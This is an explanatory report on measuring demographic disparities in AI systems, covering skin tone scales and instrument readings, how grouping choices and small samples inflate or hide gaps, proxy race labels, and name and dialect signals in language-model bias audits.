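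A person's recorded Fitzpatrick type also depends on who assigns it. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026), 52 people reported their own type and an experimenter judged it independently. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.95, but eight people classified themselves as type I, while the experimenter put only three people in that category. A high correlation shows that two methods rank people in much the same order, but the methods can still put different people in a given category.

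*Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025) found a larger mismatch among 90 patients at a veterans' hospital. Patients chose their own shade from a Fitzpatrick chart and a Monk chart, and three annotators rated photographs of their foreheads and cheeks. The annotators tended to choose darker shades than patients who had placed themselves at the light end, and lighter shades than those at the dark end.

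Cu and colleagues suggest that annotators avoid the ends of a scale. They may be right, but random error would also produce some of this pattern. Patients chose their shades without a mirror, and annotators would tend to place anyone who had picked an extreme shade by mistake closer to the middle. The study took no instrument readings, so it cannot show whether the patients' or the annotators' ratings were more accurate.

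### The Monk scale

The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-shade chart with Google and published it in the early 2020s. It asks only for a colour match, which removes the confusion with sunburn, and it covers a wide range. Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, put its lightness values at 94.3 for the lightest shade and 14.7 for the darkest, a slightly wider range than the Fitzpatrick chart they used. (Monk is one of the study's authors.)

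Bernat and colleagues found that only three of the Monk scale's ten shades match their forehead measurements well, and that the steps between shades are uneven. Many printers cannot reproduce the lightest and darkest shades and substitute the nearest colours they can make, so two hospitals may end up using different charts. Weir and colleagues could find no public account of how the shades were chosen or spaced.

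The forehead data are weak evidence that the darkest shades match nobody, because they came from eight countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The printing problem is a stronger criticism, because an evaluator who gives raters a badly printed chart has changed the scale without knowing it.

Estimates of how well raters agree on Monk shades vary a great deal:

- The FDA cites an intraclass correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 from a worldwide pool of raters. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement.
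- In the study by Weir and colleagues, two raters examined patients in person under standard lighting. Their weighted kappa was 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses.
- Cu's three annotators worked from photographs. Their kappas were 0.64, 0.36 and 0.30, depending on the pair, and the intraclass correlation was 0.64. The Fitzpatrick chart did no better or worse.

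These figures partly reflect who was in each study. In its simplest form, the intraclass correlation is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of rating errors)

Suppose raters' errors have a standard deviation of one shade. If the skin tones of the people they rate have a standard deviation of three shades, the ICC is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If that standard deviation is only 1.3 shades, the ICC is 1.69/(1.69 + 1) = 0.63, although the raters' errors are the same size. Most of Cu's patients chose similar shades for themselves, so a low ICC is less surprising there. An evaluator can't assume that an agreement figure from a more varied group holds for their own.

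Cu's annotators also agreed closely on the order of patients from light to dark. Their agreement on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.85 for the Monk scale and 0.90 for the Fitzpatrick chart. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which number to give. One annotator may have rated everyone darker than another did, which matters a good deal when a study divides people at a fixed shade.

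Errors that depend on race are more worrying, because averaging more raters of the same kind will not remove them. According to Weir and colleagues, Cook and colleagues found that the rater's race and the subject's race both affected Monk and Fitzpatrick ratings, even when measured lightness was the same. The Cook paper, *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), proposes a rival chart, and the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the work.

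### The individual typology angle

An instrument avoids the problem of human perception. Colorimeters and spectrophotometers shine a known light on the skin, measure what comes back and convert it into three numbers. L* is lightness from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines two of them:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The individual typology angle (ITA) is calculated from lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*) as the arctangent of (L* − 50)/b*, and it is higher for lighter skin. If L* is 65 and b* is 15, the fraction is 1 and the ITA is 45°, which counts as light. If L* is 35 and b* is still 15, the fraction is −1 and the ITA is −45°, which counts as dark.

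The table shows the usual category limits next to an evenly spaced alternative that Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025) use in *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*.

| Usual category | ITA | Alternative category | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | Above 55° | Very light | Above 50° |
| Light | 41° to 55° | Light | 25° to 50° |
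| Intermediate | 28° to 41° | Fair | 0° to 25° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° | Brown | −25° to 0° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° | Dark | −50° to −25° |
| Dark | Below −30° | Very dark | Below −50° |

The usual category limits are skewed towards light skin, like the Fitzpatrick scale and for much the same reason. They came from more than 35,000 measurements, all from people of European ancestry, and the first version ended at "tan", according to Weir and colleagues. Four of the six categories lie above 10°. In the study by Lipnick and colleagues, people in the "dark" category ranged from −30° to −76°, and nearly half were below −50°. Weir and colleagues used only the angle, without the categories.

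The individual typology angle appears to reflect pigment well. The FDA cites studies in which its correlation with the melanin in biopsied skin was stronger than 0.90.

### What the angle leaves out

The formula ignores a*, so two people can have the same ITA even if one has much redder skin. Bernat and colleagues say the angle therefore poorly describes differences between European and Asian skin, which lie mainly between red and yellow. Ignoring redness may matter little in an oximeter study concerned with melanin, because redness comes largely from blood, but it could matter more in a study of how a camera or a person sees a face.

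Yellowness (b*) can also change which category a person falls into. If two people both have a lightness (L*) of 35, but one has a b* of 15 and the other a b* of 10, their ITAs are −45° and −56°. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance counts skin as very dark only below −50°, so only the second person's skin would be in that category.

ITA readings also depend on the body site measured. Lipnick and colleagues found an ITA below −30° in 16.4% of measurements on the back of the fingertip, 13.6% on the forehead, 5.1% on the inner upper arm and 0.7% on the pad of the fingertip. One of Burrow's four volunteers had an ITA of −53° on the back of the index finger, which is dark under the usual categories, and 14° on the other side, which is tan.

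AI evaluators mostly work with photographs, so lighting and cameras also affect their measurements. When Burrow and colleagues raised a phone camera's exposure, the ITA of the same skin rose from negative to positive values. Weir and colleagues calculated ITA from skin images and compared it with colorimeter readings from the same patients. The intraclass correlation was between 0.00 and 0.19, depending on the imaging mode, which is close to no agreement.

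Different methods of extracting skin colour can place the same photograph in different categories. *True to Tone?* (2026) applied four methods to 827 portraits, and for about a fifth of the faces there was no single most common ITA category. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) cites similar disagreement between four methods for close-up skin images.

Cabanas and colleagues ran one emotion-recognition model on a set of web photographs and grouped the faces by skin tone in two ways, using ITA and a method based on lightness and hue. When the model labelled a dark-skinned face "surprised", it was right 83% of the time under the ITA grouping and 12% under the lightness-and-hue grouping. They consider the lightness-and-hue method more reliable, and it may be, but it put only 52 of the 2,864 images in the dark group, spread over eight emotions. With so few faces, chance could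 account for much of the difference.

Auditors of image generators can partly control the lighting. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked for plain portraits in the style of an ID photo, then measured skin tone from the images. Balestrio used the background to correct the colour balance.

### Why there is no gold standard

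Instruments placed directly on the skin can also give different readings. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of their 52 participants with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Both were precise, but the Nix readings were on average 36° lower, so at least one device had a large bias.

The FDA's draft guidance asks for at least 12.5% of participants to have an ITA below −50°, or seven people in a group of this size. Nine people met that threshold when measured with the Nix, and two did when measured with the Delfin. A manufacturer could therefore pass or fail the requirement with the same volunteers, depending on which device it used.

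The Nix is probably the inaccurate instrument. It gave one person who reported very light skin an ITA of −32°, and earlier studies also found that its readings were too dark. Instruments can agree, but evaluators have to check that theirs do. Lipnick and colleagues, for example, saw no difference between the distributions of readings from the Delfin and from a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer in 262 people.

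Biopsy comes closest to measuring melanin itself, but taking skin samples from hundreds of volunteers is impractical, and whoever examines the samples still has to decide where one layer of skin ends and the next begins. Some devices report a "melanin index" instead. Bernat and colleagues point out that manufacturers calculate it with different wavelengths and formulas, so values from different manufacturers' devices are not interchangeable.

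"Skin colour" covers more than one construct, so no single reference measure could be right for every use. Melanin is a sensible target for an oximeter, because it absorbs the device's light. For a face recogniser, the light that reaches the camera matters more. A study of discrimination may need to measure how other people perceive someone's skin.

### How far the scales agree

In the largest direct comparison, Lipnick and colleagues assessed 789 adults, who were either healthy volunteers in oximeter tests or intensive care patients, and examined how many each method would class as dark.

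| Method | Who counts as dark | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick colour chart | Types V and VI | 26% |
| Race | Black or African American | 23% |
| Monk scale | The three darkest shades | 16% |
| ITA, forehead | Below −30° | 14% |
| ITA, forehead | Below −50° | 7% |

This group would meet the FDA's 2013 recommendation of 15% "darkly pigmented" volunteers under the first three definitions but not the other two. A manufacturer using a Fitzpatrick chart could honestly report a diverse group that included few people with very dark skin.

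Some people also fell into different groups on the two scales. Of those in the dark group on the Fitzpatrick chart, 41% were in the medium group on the Monk scale. People in the medium Monk group had Fitzpatrick ratings from I to VI, so no table could reliably convert one rating into the other.

The choice of scale can affect what an AI evaluation finds. Weir and colleagues gave 587 images of apparently harmless skin lesions to ADAE, an open-source program that estimates the risk of melanoma. If skin colour made no difference, the scores should have been distributed similarly for every group. Only type VI stood out when the images were grouped by Fitzpatrick type. Grouping them by Monk shade showed larger differences, with higher average scores for shades 8 and 9. Weir and colleagues conclude that the Monk scale may be better at revealing such disparities. That is plausible, but there were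 only 27 images for shade 8 and 11 for shade 9, compared with 99 for type VI, and small samples differ more by chance.

### When to keep the Fitzpatrick scale

The original questionnaire is still useful to doctors choosing ultraviolet doses, who want to know how a patient's skin reacts to light. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* also lists predicting skin cancer risk and tolerance of laser treatment or chemical peels among the Fitzpatrick scale's proper uses. If an AI system recommended ultraviolet doses, Fitzpatrick type would be a reasonable way to group patients when testing it.

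The Fitzpatrick scale has critics even in dermatology. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021) argue in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* that it has been of limited use because people in different parts of the world see their own skin differently, particularly people with darker skin.

The other reason to keep the Fitzpatrick scale is continuity. Bernat and colleagues found it to be the most cited of the skin scales they reviewed, and researchers who drop it can no longer compare new results with decades of old ones. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues kept it for consistency with their own earlier work, while recommending that studies use several methods side by side. Recording a Fitzpatrick type alongside an instrument reading takes little extra effort. But comparisons with old data are valid only if both studies determined the type in the same way, because a type based on answers about sunburn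 and one based on matching skin to a swatch measure different things.

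## How the number and borders of groups change the measured gap

Skin colour varies continuously, and an evaluator can divide even named categories such as race more or less finely. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many groups to compare and where to draw the borders. These decisions can greatly change the largest gap between groups, even if the system and its errors stay the same.

### Merging groups can hide a gap

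Suppose a program looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of cancers it finds. If it finds a share r₁ of the n₁ cancers in one group and r₂ of the n₂ cancers in another, its rate for the two groups together is

r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The merged group's rate is a weighted average of r₁ and r₂, so it lies between them. This means that merging groups can't widen the largest gap between any two groups, and splitting a group can't narrow it.

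The argument also applies to accuracy and false positive rates, but not to the area under the curve (AUC), which also compares people across the merged groups. Two equally large groups can each have a perfect AUC of 1 and a combined AUC of 0.75 if the healthy people in one group get higher scores than the sick people in the other.

The measured gap also depends on where the borders between groups fall. Suppose we order patients from lightest to darkest skin and divide them into six bands with equal numbers of cancers. The program finds 80% of the cancers in every band except bands 3 and 4, where it finds 50%.

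| Groups compared | Detection rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate bands | 80%, 80%, 50%, 50%, 80%, 80% | 30 points |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 80%, 50%, 80% | 30 points |
| 1, 2–3, 4–5, 6 | 80%, 65%, 65%, 80% | 15 points |
| 1–3, 4–6 | 70%, 70% | 0 points |

An evaluator who compared only a lighter half with a darker half would find no disparity. The four-group version also has a smaller gap than the three-group one. The rule about splitting doesn't apply here because it requires the finer groups to *nest*, meaning that each one lies entirely inside one coarser group, and the group made of bands 2 and 3 crosses a border between coarser groups.

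The groups in one published scheme don't always fit inside those of another. Cabanas and colleagues divided faces into three groups at individual typology angles (ITAs) of 55° and 30°, whereas the usual six categories have a border at 28°. A face at 29° is therefore "dark" in their scheme but "intermediate" in the usual one.

There is good evidence that merging groups hides disparities in practice. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department, where patients reported their race in 26 specific groups that nest within four broad ones. They tested models that predict outcomes such as hospital admission. For 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and performance measure, the models' performance varied more among specific groups within a broad group than among the four broad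 groups.

A broad category can conceal large differences between the groups within it because its miss rate is a weighted average of theirs. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's coding counts as White, were admitted less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of their admissions. But they accounted for only about 0.6% of the visits by White patients. Even if the model missed 20 percentage points more of their admissions, the miss rate for White patients would rise by only about 0.1 points.

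### Splitting groups can create a gap

Splitting groups makes each one smaller, and results for small groups vary more by chance. Suppose the program finds 70% of cancers in every group, so there is no true disparity. In a group with n cancers, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 6.5 percentage points for 50 cancers and 4.6 for 100. For groups of equal size, the largest gap between measured rates averages roughly 1.69 times this standard error with three groups and 2.53 times with six.

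Six groups of 50 will therefore show an average gap of about 16 points. If we put the same patients into three groups of 100, the average gap is about 8.

| Number of groups | Average gap, 300 cancers in total | Gap that chance exceeds one time in 20, 300 cancers | Average gap, 3,000 cancers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 8 points | 15 points | 2 points |
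| 6 | 16 points | 26 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 26 points | 37 points | 8 points |

With 300 cancers and six groups, an evaluator could easily measure a 20-point gap in a program that works equally well for everyone.

Other summaries have the same problem. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six, including the largest gap and the variance between groups, and found that all six overstate true disparities on average. Their example is a model evaluated across 15 age groups and 40 language groups. If users are spread evenly over the groups, the model will tend to look more unequal by language even when the true differences are the same.

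For the variance, the excess has a simple form. If σₖ is the standard error of the result for group k, then

expected measured variance = true variance + average of σₖ²

Very small groups have a disproportionate effect on that average. To check whether small groups explained their result, Movva and colleagues shrank the broad groups to the average size of the specific ones, and the result held. That check is a little too lenient, because their specific groups were very uneven in size. Chance adds about five times as much variance to groups of 100 and 1,900 as to two groups of 1,000, although the average size is the same. But they also found that some specific groups differed from their broad group by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of comparisons, and this evidence doesn't depend on the check.

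### Three skin-tone groups against six

A study of skin-lesion classifiers shows how hard it can be to separate these effects. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) trained four neural network architectures to tell malignant from benign lesions. They used two public image collections, BCN20000 and HAM10000, and measured the gaps among three skin-tone groups and then among six. The table gives the largest gaps, in percentage points, averaged over the four architectures. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms.

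| | BCN20000, 3 groups | BCN20000, 6 groups | HAM10000, 3 groups | HAM10000, 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 16.6 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| False positive rate | 13.9 | 24.5 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| F1 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 48.3 |

Every gap Paxton and colleagues measured was larger with six groups, for every architecture and in both collections. The average gap in true positive rates across both collections rose from 20.9 to 28.6 points.

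That consistency may be due to arithmetic alone. If each of the six groups falls within one of the three, then no gap in accuracy or in either error rate could have shrunk. The paper doesn't report the borders of either set of groups, so readers can't check whether they nest this way. If they don't, some of the change could come from moving the borders.

Only the size of the rise is informative, and chance could account for all of it. With six equal groups of about 65 malignant images each and no true differences, the gap would rise by about 7.7 points on average, from 7 with three groups to 15 with six. But with equal groups, chance wouldn't explain why the three-group gap was already 20.9 points. It should also roughly double the gap, and the observed gap grew by only 37%. So some of the disparity is probably real, unless the groups were very uneven, in which case one tiny group could largely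 determine both gaps. We would need the number of malignant images in each group to settle this.

The F1 results for HAM10000 suggest that some groups were tiny. The F1 gaps grew by 33 to 42 points, and Paxton and colleagues say a few misclassified images may have been responsible. They conclude that broad groups can lead evaluators to underestimate disparities. That's true in general, but their six-group figures could just as well be overestimates.

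### Finer groups in training

Developers also use group labels to train models, where the effect of finer labels is a separate question. For *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained skin-lesion classifiers on images from particular Fitzpatrick types. They trained one model only on types I and II, another only on types III and IV, and a third on a mixture of all four. Each had 165 training images, and the researchers tested all of them on the same groups, with 50 images per group.

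| Tested on | Trained on the matching types | Trained on types I to IV |
|---|---|---|
| Types I and II | AUC 0.87 | AUC 0.84 |
| Types III and IV | AUC 0.89 | AUC 0.86 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign lesions the model recognises as benign, also fell by 4 points in both groups. The fall was statistically significant only for types I and II, and even that significance may be overstated, because the 20 runs behind each average drew on the same pool of images and so weren't independent.

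Shah and colleagues see this as evidence that coarse labels can harm performance. But they kept the training set at 165 images, so the mixed model saw fewer images of each type. A developer who merged two groups would usually have more images to train on, which might make up for the loss.

*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) found that training on the finest group labels did not always produce the smallest gap in true positive rates. It trained models with Asian and Pacific Islander people labeled as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. For every model, it measured the largest gap among the finest groups, so the results are comparable.

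### Fitting a curve instead

An evaluator can avoid borders between groups by treating skin colour as continuous. Let p(z) be the chance that the system is right about a patient whose skin colour is z. The evaluator fits a single curve for p(z) to all the patients, instead of computing one rate per group. Each estimate then draws on patients with similar skin colour.

Paxton and colleagues did this in several steps. They calculated the ITA of every skin pixel in an image and measured how far that distribution of values was from the distribution in a reference image. They sorted the images by this distance z and counted the correct answers in each narrow range. Then they fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, separately for malignant and benign lesions. Their measure of disparity is

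Δ(z) = |p(z) − p(0)| / z

where p(0) is the estimated performance at the reference colour. The fitted curves rose and fell along the range, which three broad groups could well have averaged out.

The method replaces decisions about borders with others, such as how smooth the curve should be. In the six-band example above, a straight line through the detection rates would be flat and would miss the 30-point dip in the middle. A very flexible curve would show the dip but would also follow chance variation. Paxton and colleagues added a penalty for sharp bends, and a different penalty could produce a different curve.

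The choice of reference image also matters. A distance has no direction, so a lighter patient and a darker one can have the same z unless the reference lies at one end of the range. An earlier version of the method dealt with this by giving the distance a plus or minus sign.

An evaluator who wants a single number still has to decide which points on the curve to compare. Comparing typical patients with dark and light skin, as the EXAKT oximeter study did, is safer than comparing the two extremes, because few patients are at the ends of the range and estimates there depend largely on the curve's assumed shape. Paxton and colleagues say that the shortage of dark skin in their data may make their estimates unstable.

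No choice of method can make up for groups with too few people or none. *Envisage* (Agarwal and Bhrany, 2026) presents a system that edits a patient's photograph to preview the result of nose surgery. The paper breaks down some of its results by Monk shade for 65 patients who had nose, eyelid or facelift surgery. Five of the ten shades had no patients. The breakdown excludes the only patient with shade 8, so the darkest group reported is shade 7, which had four patients.

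A face-recognition model gave the original and edited photographs an average similarity of 0.793 for shade 7, compared with 0.876 for shades 5 and 6. A single patient could have caused this apparent disparity, since three scores of 0.876 and one of 0.544 average 0.793. The mix of operations could also matter, because a facelift changes more of the face than eyelid surgery does.

Agarwal and Bhrany say that four patients are too few for a firm conclusion. They estimate that they would need 25 to 40 per shade to detect a difference of 0.05 in their quality score. That looks optimistic, because the spread of scores implied by their main results suggests about 70 per shade, even with a very large comparison group.

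### Intersecting groups

Groups also shrink quickly when an evaluator combines attributes. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 groups, so a test with 1,000 people averages about 21 per group. Lum and colleagues found that in a census dataset fairness researchers often use, some combinations of race and sex had fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one.

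Comparing one attribute at a time merges combinations of attributes, which can hide gaps between them. Suppose a program detects 80% of cancers in light-skinned women and dark-skinned men, but 60% in dark-skinned women and light-skinned men. If the four groups have equal numbers of cancers, the rate is 70% for each sex and each skin tone, so neither comparison reveals the 20-point gap. *Gender Shades* found the highest error rate for a combination, darker-skinned women.

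Combining attributes can reverse a difference. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) gives an example from US intensive care records, though it concerns patients' outcomes rather than a system's performance. Asian patients died in hospital slightly less often than white patients (9.39% against 9.77%). Among patients admitted with cardiac arrest, however, 40.74% of Asian patients died, compared with 21.29% of white patients. The records include only 522 Asian patients, and 40.74% would match 11 deaths among 27 patients. If those were the counts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 59%.

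Many evaluators don't have data on enough people to group them by more than one attribute. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) studied a model that predicts COVID-19 risk, using records with 8 answers about race and 48 about ethnicity. The sample was too small to group people by both, so the researchers treated Hispanic or Latino as a category alongside the racial groups.

An algorithm can also find the groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes, and from 61% to 92% across 15 groups found by a clustering algorithm.

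But the algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups, which creates some of the difference between them. The group with 61% accuracy consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the model had labelled positive. Any such group will have detection and false positive rates near 100%, whoever the patients are. The method is more useful for finding groups to investigate. Two other groups had similar recorded attributes, mainly tubes and other devices visible in the image, yet their detection rates differed by 24 points, which suggests that something unrecorded was affecting the model.

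### Telling real gaps from chance

The simplest check is to estimate how large a gap chance would produce. An evaluator can shuffle the group labels among the patients with cancer, calculate the largest gap and repeat this thousands of times. If the real gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, there is little evidence of a disparity. The check works only if the evaluator chose the groups beforehand, because someone who tries many sets of borders can usually find one with a large gap.

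Confidence intervals help, but the usual way of calculating them, the *bootstrap*, can fail badly for gaps. The evaluator draws new samples at random from the test data and sees how much the result varies. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups for which a model was equally accurate, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 simulations, the 95% bootstrap interval for that variance never contained zero, because the original sample already contains chance differences between groups and resampling adds more.

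The proposed correction subtracts both amounts of chance variation. The corrected intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario. In a model that predicts income, apparent disparities in true positive rates by race and by age were no longer statistically significant after the correction. The smallest groups were too small to provide much evidence either way, so this result doesn't prove that the model treats the groups equally.

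*Partial pooling* gives better estimates for individual groups by moving each result towards the overall average, and moving small groups the most:

adjusted rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and σ is the standard error of the group's measured rate. Suppose the overall detection rate is 70%, τ is 5 points, and a program finds half of the cancers in one group. The adjusted rate is about 66% if the group has 20 cancers and about 53% if it has 500.

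For intersecting groups, a regression model can share information between groups that have an attribute in common. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found this kind of method considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for small groups. But sharing information this way can hide a real disparity, because it makes a small group that is served much worse than the others look closer to average. And a model that only added an effect of sex to an effect of skin tone would predict 70% for all four groups in the example above. It's therefore important to test how well the model fits, as that paper does.

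Many evaluators set a minimum group size instead. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* required 300 people per group, with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) used a minimum of 100, which left many combinations of attributes blank. It proposes filling these gaps with synthetic data. Estimates made this way were closer to the true values than those from the test data alone, although a generator trained on few members of a group may not represent them well.

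A minimum group size prevents the worst false alarms, but it can also exclude the worst-served group and shrink the largest measured gap. An evaluator who leaves a group out should therefore list it as untested. Recruiting more people from small groups is more reliable, but it can require large samples. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% detection rate from a 60% one, an evaluator needs about 350 cancers in each group.

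## When group labels are wrong or stand in for something else

An evaluator can choose sensible groups but assign people to the wrong ones. Often the records contain only a *proxy label*, an attribute used in place of the one that matters, such as race for skin colour or a first name for race. Random labelling mistakes make a real disparity look smaller. Mistakes related to the outcome can make a disparity look smaller or larger, or make one appear where none exists.

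### Random mistakes

Suppose a system's error rate is r_A in group A and r_B in group B. Of the people labelled A, a share p really belong to A. Of the people labelled B, a share q really belong to A. If mislabelled people have the same error rate as the rest of their true group, then

rate among people labelled A = p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B

rate among people labelled B = q × r_A + (1 − q) × r_B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

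measured gap = (p − q) × true gap

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.15, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.5 points. Testing more people won't correct this, because each measured rate would still average over people from both groups.

When one group is small, even labels that are mostly right can greatly shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to group A and the rest to group B, and the labels are right for 90% of each group. Then 90 members of A and 90 members of B are labelled A, so only half the people with that label belong to A. About 1% of the people labelled B belong to A. The measured gap is therefore about half the true one.

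An evaluator who knows p and q can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by p − q, although this also increases the margin of error. This correction works only if the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the outcome.

### Mistakes related to the outcome

Suppose a face recogniser works equally well on light and dark skin, but fails on half of all underexposed photographs and on 5% of well-lit ones. An evaluator tests it on 1,000 photographs of people with light skin and 1,000 of people with dark skin, and a fifth of each set is underexposed. The true error rate is 14% in both groups. But the program the evaluator uses to label skin tone labels everyone in an underexposed photograph as dark-skinned. The 800 photographs labelled light then contain 40 errors (5%), and the 1,200 labelled dark contain 240 (20%). The evaluator would report a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups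 that have the same error rate.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose registration records include self-reported race. They also inferred each voter's race with an algorithm that combines first name, surname and place of residence. The algorithm labelled about a third of Black voters white. They then compared car insurance premiums.

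| Grouping | How much more Black voters pay per month than white voters |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Inferred race, counting only the mixing of groups | $1.71 |
| Inferred race, using the actual premiums | $3.42 |

Black voters made up 74% of those labelled Black and 11% of those labelled white. The two-group formula therefore gives 0.63 × $2.66, or about $1.68, close to the second figure. The third figure is larger because both labelling mistakes and premiums depend on where people live. The algorithm tends to label people with the most common race in their area, so it is more likely to label a Black voter white in a mostly white area, where premiums are usually lower. Dividing the $3.42 by 0.63 to correct it would give about $5.40, roughly twice the true difference.

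Location has an unusually strong effect here because Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. Even so, the direction of the distortion varied. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the inferred labels slightly understated the difference from white voters.

### Race in place of skin colour

Many studies of pulse oximeters group patients by race, although the suspected cause of the misreadings is melanin. Shi, Goodall and colleagues (2022), in *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, pooled these studies separately from those that grouped patients by skin pigmentation.

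| Patients | Average bias, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 1.11 | 0.29 to 1.93 |
| Light skin | −0.35 | −1.36 to 0.67 |
| Black or African American | 1.52 | 0.95 to 2.09 |
| White | 0.55 | −0.21 to 1.31 |

Oximeters overestimated oxygen more for Black patients than for patients with dark skin, but the two intervals overlap heavily. The disparity, meaning the difference between groups, is larger by skin tone (1.46 points between dark and light skin) than by race (0.97 points). Neither comparison is reliable evidence of whether race or pigment matters more, because the figures come from different sets of studies.

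Errors in both directions are plausible. Black people's skin colour varies widely, so grouping by race mixes people with different amounts of melanin. If melanin were the only cause, this mixing would shrink the gap, as the formula predicts.

Race may also be linked to other causes of inaccurate readings. Shi and colleagues mention other illnesses, movement and age as possible influences on accuracy, and Cabanas, Fuentes-Guajardo and colleagues (2022), in *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, add body temperature and altitude. A weak pulse seems to worsen the effect of dark skin. If Black patients at a hospital were more seriously ill on average, or had poorer circulation in their fingers, a comparison by race would include those effects. To separate the causes, researchers would have to record race, skin colour and circulation for the same patients.

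Skin colour labels also contain mistakes. Some studies listed in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* sorted patients by eye or on a three-step scale. When Shi and colleagues excluded studies that used no standard skin scale, the estimate for dark skin fell to 0.89 points, with an interval from −1.37 to 3.14.

A manufacturer trying to fix an oximeter needs to know about skin pigment. But race is the right label for a hospital that wants to know whether its Black patients are getting less accurate readings, whatever the cause.

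### Names and dialects as signals of race

People rarely tell a chatbot their race, so auditors of language models often signal it with a name. The method comes from a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, described in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026). They sent employers fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names got more replies than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) applied the method to 19 models, using 211 short biographies in which only the name changed.

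In this kind of test, perceived race may be the right attribute to measure. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a name is acting on the race the name suggests, regardless of how the applicant identifies. The same is true of a language model given only the name.

Names suggest social class as well as race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four language models and a panel of people what the names it used conveyed. The models recognised the intended race every time. People read the Black-sounding names as lower-status 56% of the time, while the rate for the models ranged from 0% to 93%. A model that penalises these names could be reacting to race, class or both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that names can also suggest a region or a wave of immigration.

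Whether a model penalises a name for suggesting race or class may matter little to the applicant, who loses the job either way, and that is a good reason to count both results as harms. But a developer needs to know the cause, because training a model to ignore race might not stop it from penalising names that sound poor. Auditors could find out by varying race while keeping perceived class the same.

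The size and direction of the measured bias can also depend on which signal researchers use to indicate a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Tonneau and colleagues found this by comparing different signals for the same groups, using 14.8 million prompts. The signals changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped.

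According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when a prompt stated their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. The difference was especially large in newer models trained with human feedback. An audit that used only prompts stating race would have missed this prejudice.

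Dialect also carries social prestige. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models and found that they associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. The models did not consistently do this with Nigerian Standard English, which has the same racial and national associations as Pidgin but more prestige. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), however, warns against treating such results as only about language, because people often judge a way of speaking by the people they associate with it.

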